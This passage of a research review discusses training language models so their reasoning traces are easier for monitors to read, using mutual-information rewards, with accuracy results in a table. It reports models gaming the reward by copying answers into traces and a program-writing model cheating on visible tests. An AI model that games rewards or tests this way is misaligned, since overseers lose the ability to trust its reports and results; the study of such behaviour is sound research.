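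A model could also try to raise its score by copying the answer into the trace, though this does not help if the same answer is equally predictable from the other traces. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B under the mutual-information reward and told it in the prompt that the grader favoured traces from which the answer was predictable. The share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. But the grading model classified only about 1% of traces as deliberate attempts to exploit the reward, and the average score rose only modestly.

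*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) objects that the objective can reward information unrelated to what a monitor wants to know. If the trace of a programming model lists the names it will give its variables, the program becomes easier to predict, but a monitor learns nothing about whether the program cheats. In the notation of the earlier paper, if a is the property of interest, such as cheating, and a depends only on the prompt and output, then

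I(y; z | x) = I(a; z | x) + I(y; z | a, x)

The objective increases the sum on the left, but monitoring depends on the term for a. Anwar and colleagues accept this because using the sum means they don't have to choose a in advance.

They also suggest rewarding readability more directly by calculating the mutual information with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's. A trace that the monitor couldn't decode would then get little reward. This is close to training with a frozen reader and has the same drawback when the reader is weak. The researchers expected it to be harder to estimate and optimise, and left it for future work.

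### What readability costs in accuracy

The results on accuracy are mixed. The table compares runs trained with and without the pressure on the trace. For the AIME rows, the mutual-information stage came after other training and had a budget of 1.

| Pressure on the trace | Model and task | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per token | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 53.9% | 35.6% |
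| Length penalty when all attempts are correct | GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| Mutual information, after ordinary training | GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 77.9% | 80.8% |
| Mutual information, after the length penalty | GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 58.8% | 64.2% |
| Mutual information, in place of a task reward | GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 81.6% is the figure with it; 91.4% with a task reward | 81.6% |

The last row compares a run trained for mutual information with one trained for correct answers, which reached 91.4%. The ten-point gap may not be a reliable estimate of how much accuracy is lost by training for mutual information, because two further runs trained that way reached 91.3% and 90.0% when the prompt also described what the grader favoured. The gain from 77.9% to 80.8% on AIME is also uncertain, because the benchmark has only 60 problems, with four attempts at each.

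The length penalties reduced both accuracy and monitorability, so they are not evidence of a trade-off between the two. They removed some reasoning that both the model and its readers needed. Restoring part of that reasoning improved accuracy and monitorability, though accuracy on AIME remained well below its original level.

These results have only limited bearing on Sullivan and Koller's claim, based on their Theorem 3, that developers can't make frontier models' traces easier to monitor without harming performance. The claim concerns the highest reward a model could reach, and a model that becomes both more readable and more accurate was below that maximum to begin with. The mutual-information results do show that a developer can sometimes make an existing model's traces more informative with little or no loss of performance.

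DeepSeek's language reward and the prover-verifier game are closer tests, because each allows a comparison between training with and without pressure towards readability. In both, that pressure reduced accuracy. But each tested only one way of encouraging readability, and another might reduce accuracy less. Neither result shows that the most accurate model must be hard to read. A better test would compare otherwise identical training runs with and without a frozen reader, using problems hard enough that the models need their traces. Both runs would last equally long and continue until accuracy stopped rising.

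Reward and accuracy can also move in opposite directions when the grading is flawed. The degraded program-writing model's task reward measured only the visible tests, which it passed 97.5% of the time. After the mutual-information training with the divergence limit, that rate fell to 75.2% because the model cheated less, but far more of its programs passed every test.
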